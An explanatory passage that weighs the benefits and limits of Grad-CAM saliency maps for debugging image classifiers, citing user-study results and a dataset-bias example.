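Even if most of these criticisms hold, there are reasons to use Grad-CAM. A map needs one run of the network and part of a backward pass, whereas occlusion needs a separate run for every patch. Most people who work with image classifiers have seen such maps before. The maps are coarse but easy to read, and checking whether a classifier relies on the animal or the snow doesn't require fine detail. In the test with huskies and wolves, people with Grad-CAM maps predicted 77.6% of the classifier's answers after only five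 examples, compared with 55.7% for people without them.

Developers can also tolerate false alarms better than ordinary users can. If a map wrongly suggests that a classifier uses the background, a developer loses an hour checking. In the doctor and nurse example, a map highlighting faces and hair was enough to prompt a count of men and women in the training images, which led to a better classifier.

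This defence covers only the faults that a coarse map can show. A blurred background, a small tag next to the object or a misleading texture on the object may leave a map that looks normal. People who take such a map as a sign that the classifier is sound may be worse off than if they had seen no map and stayed cautious. Speed is also a smaller advantage than it seems, because there are other quick aids. The confidence score takes no extra computation, and similar training photographs helped people more than Grad-CAM did on ImageNet.

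A developer can look through the maps of a few hundred images for odd highlights and test those by occlusion. A user who must accept or reject a single answer gets much less from the map, because they rarely have time for such a test.
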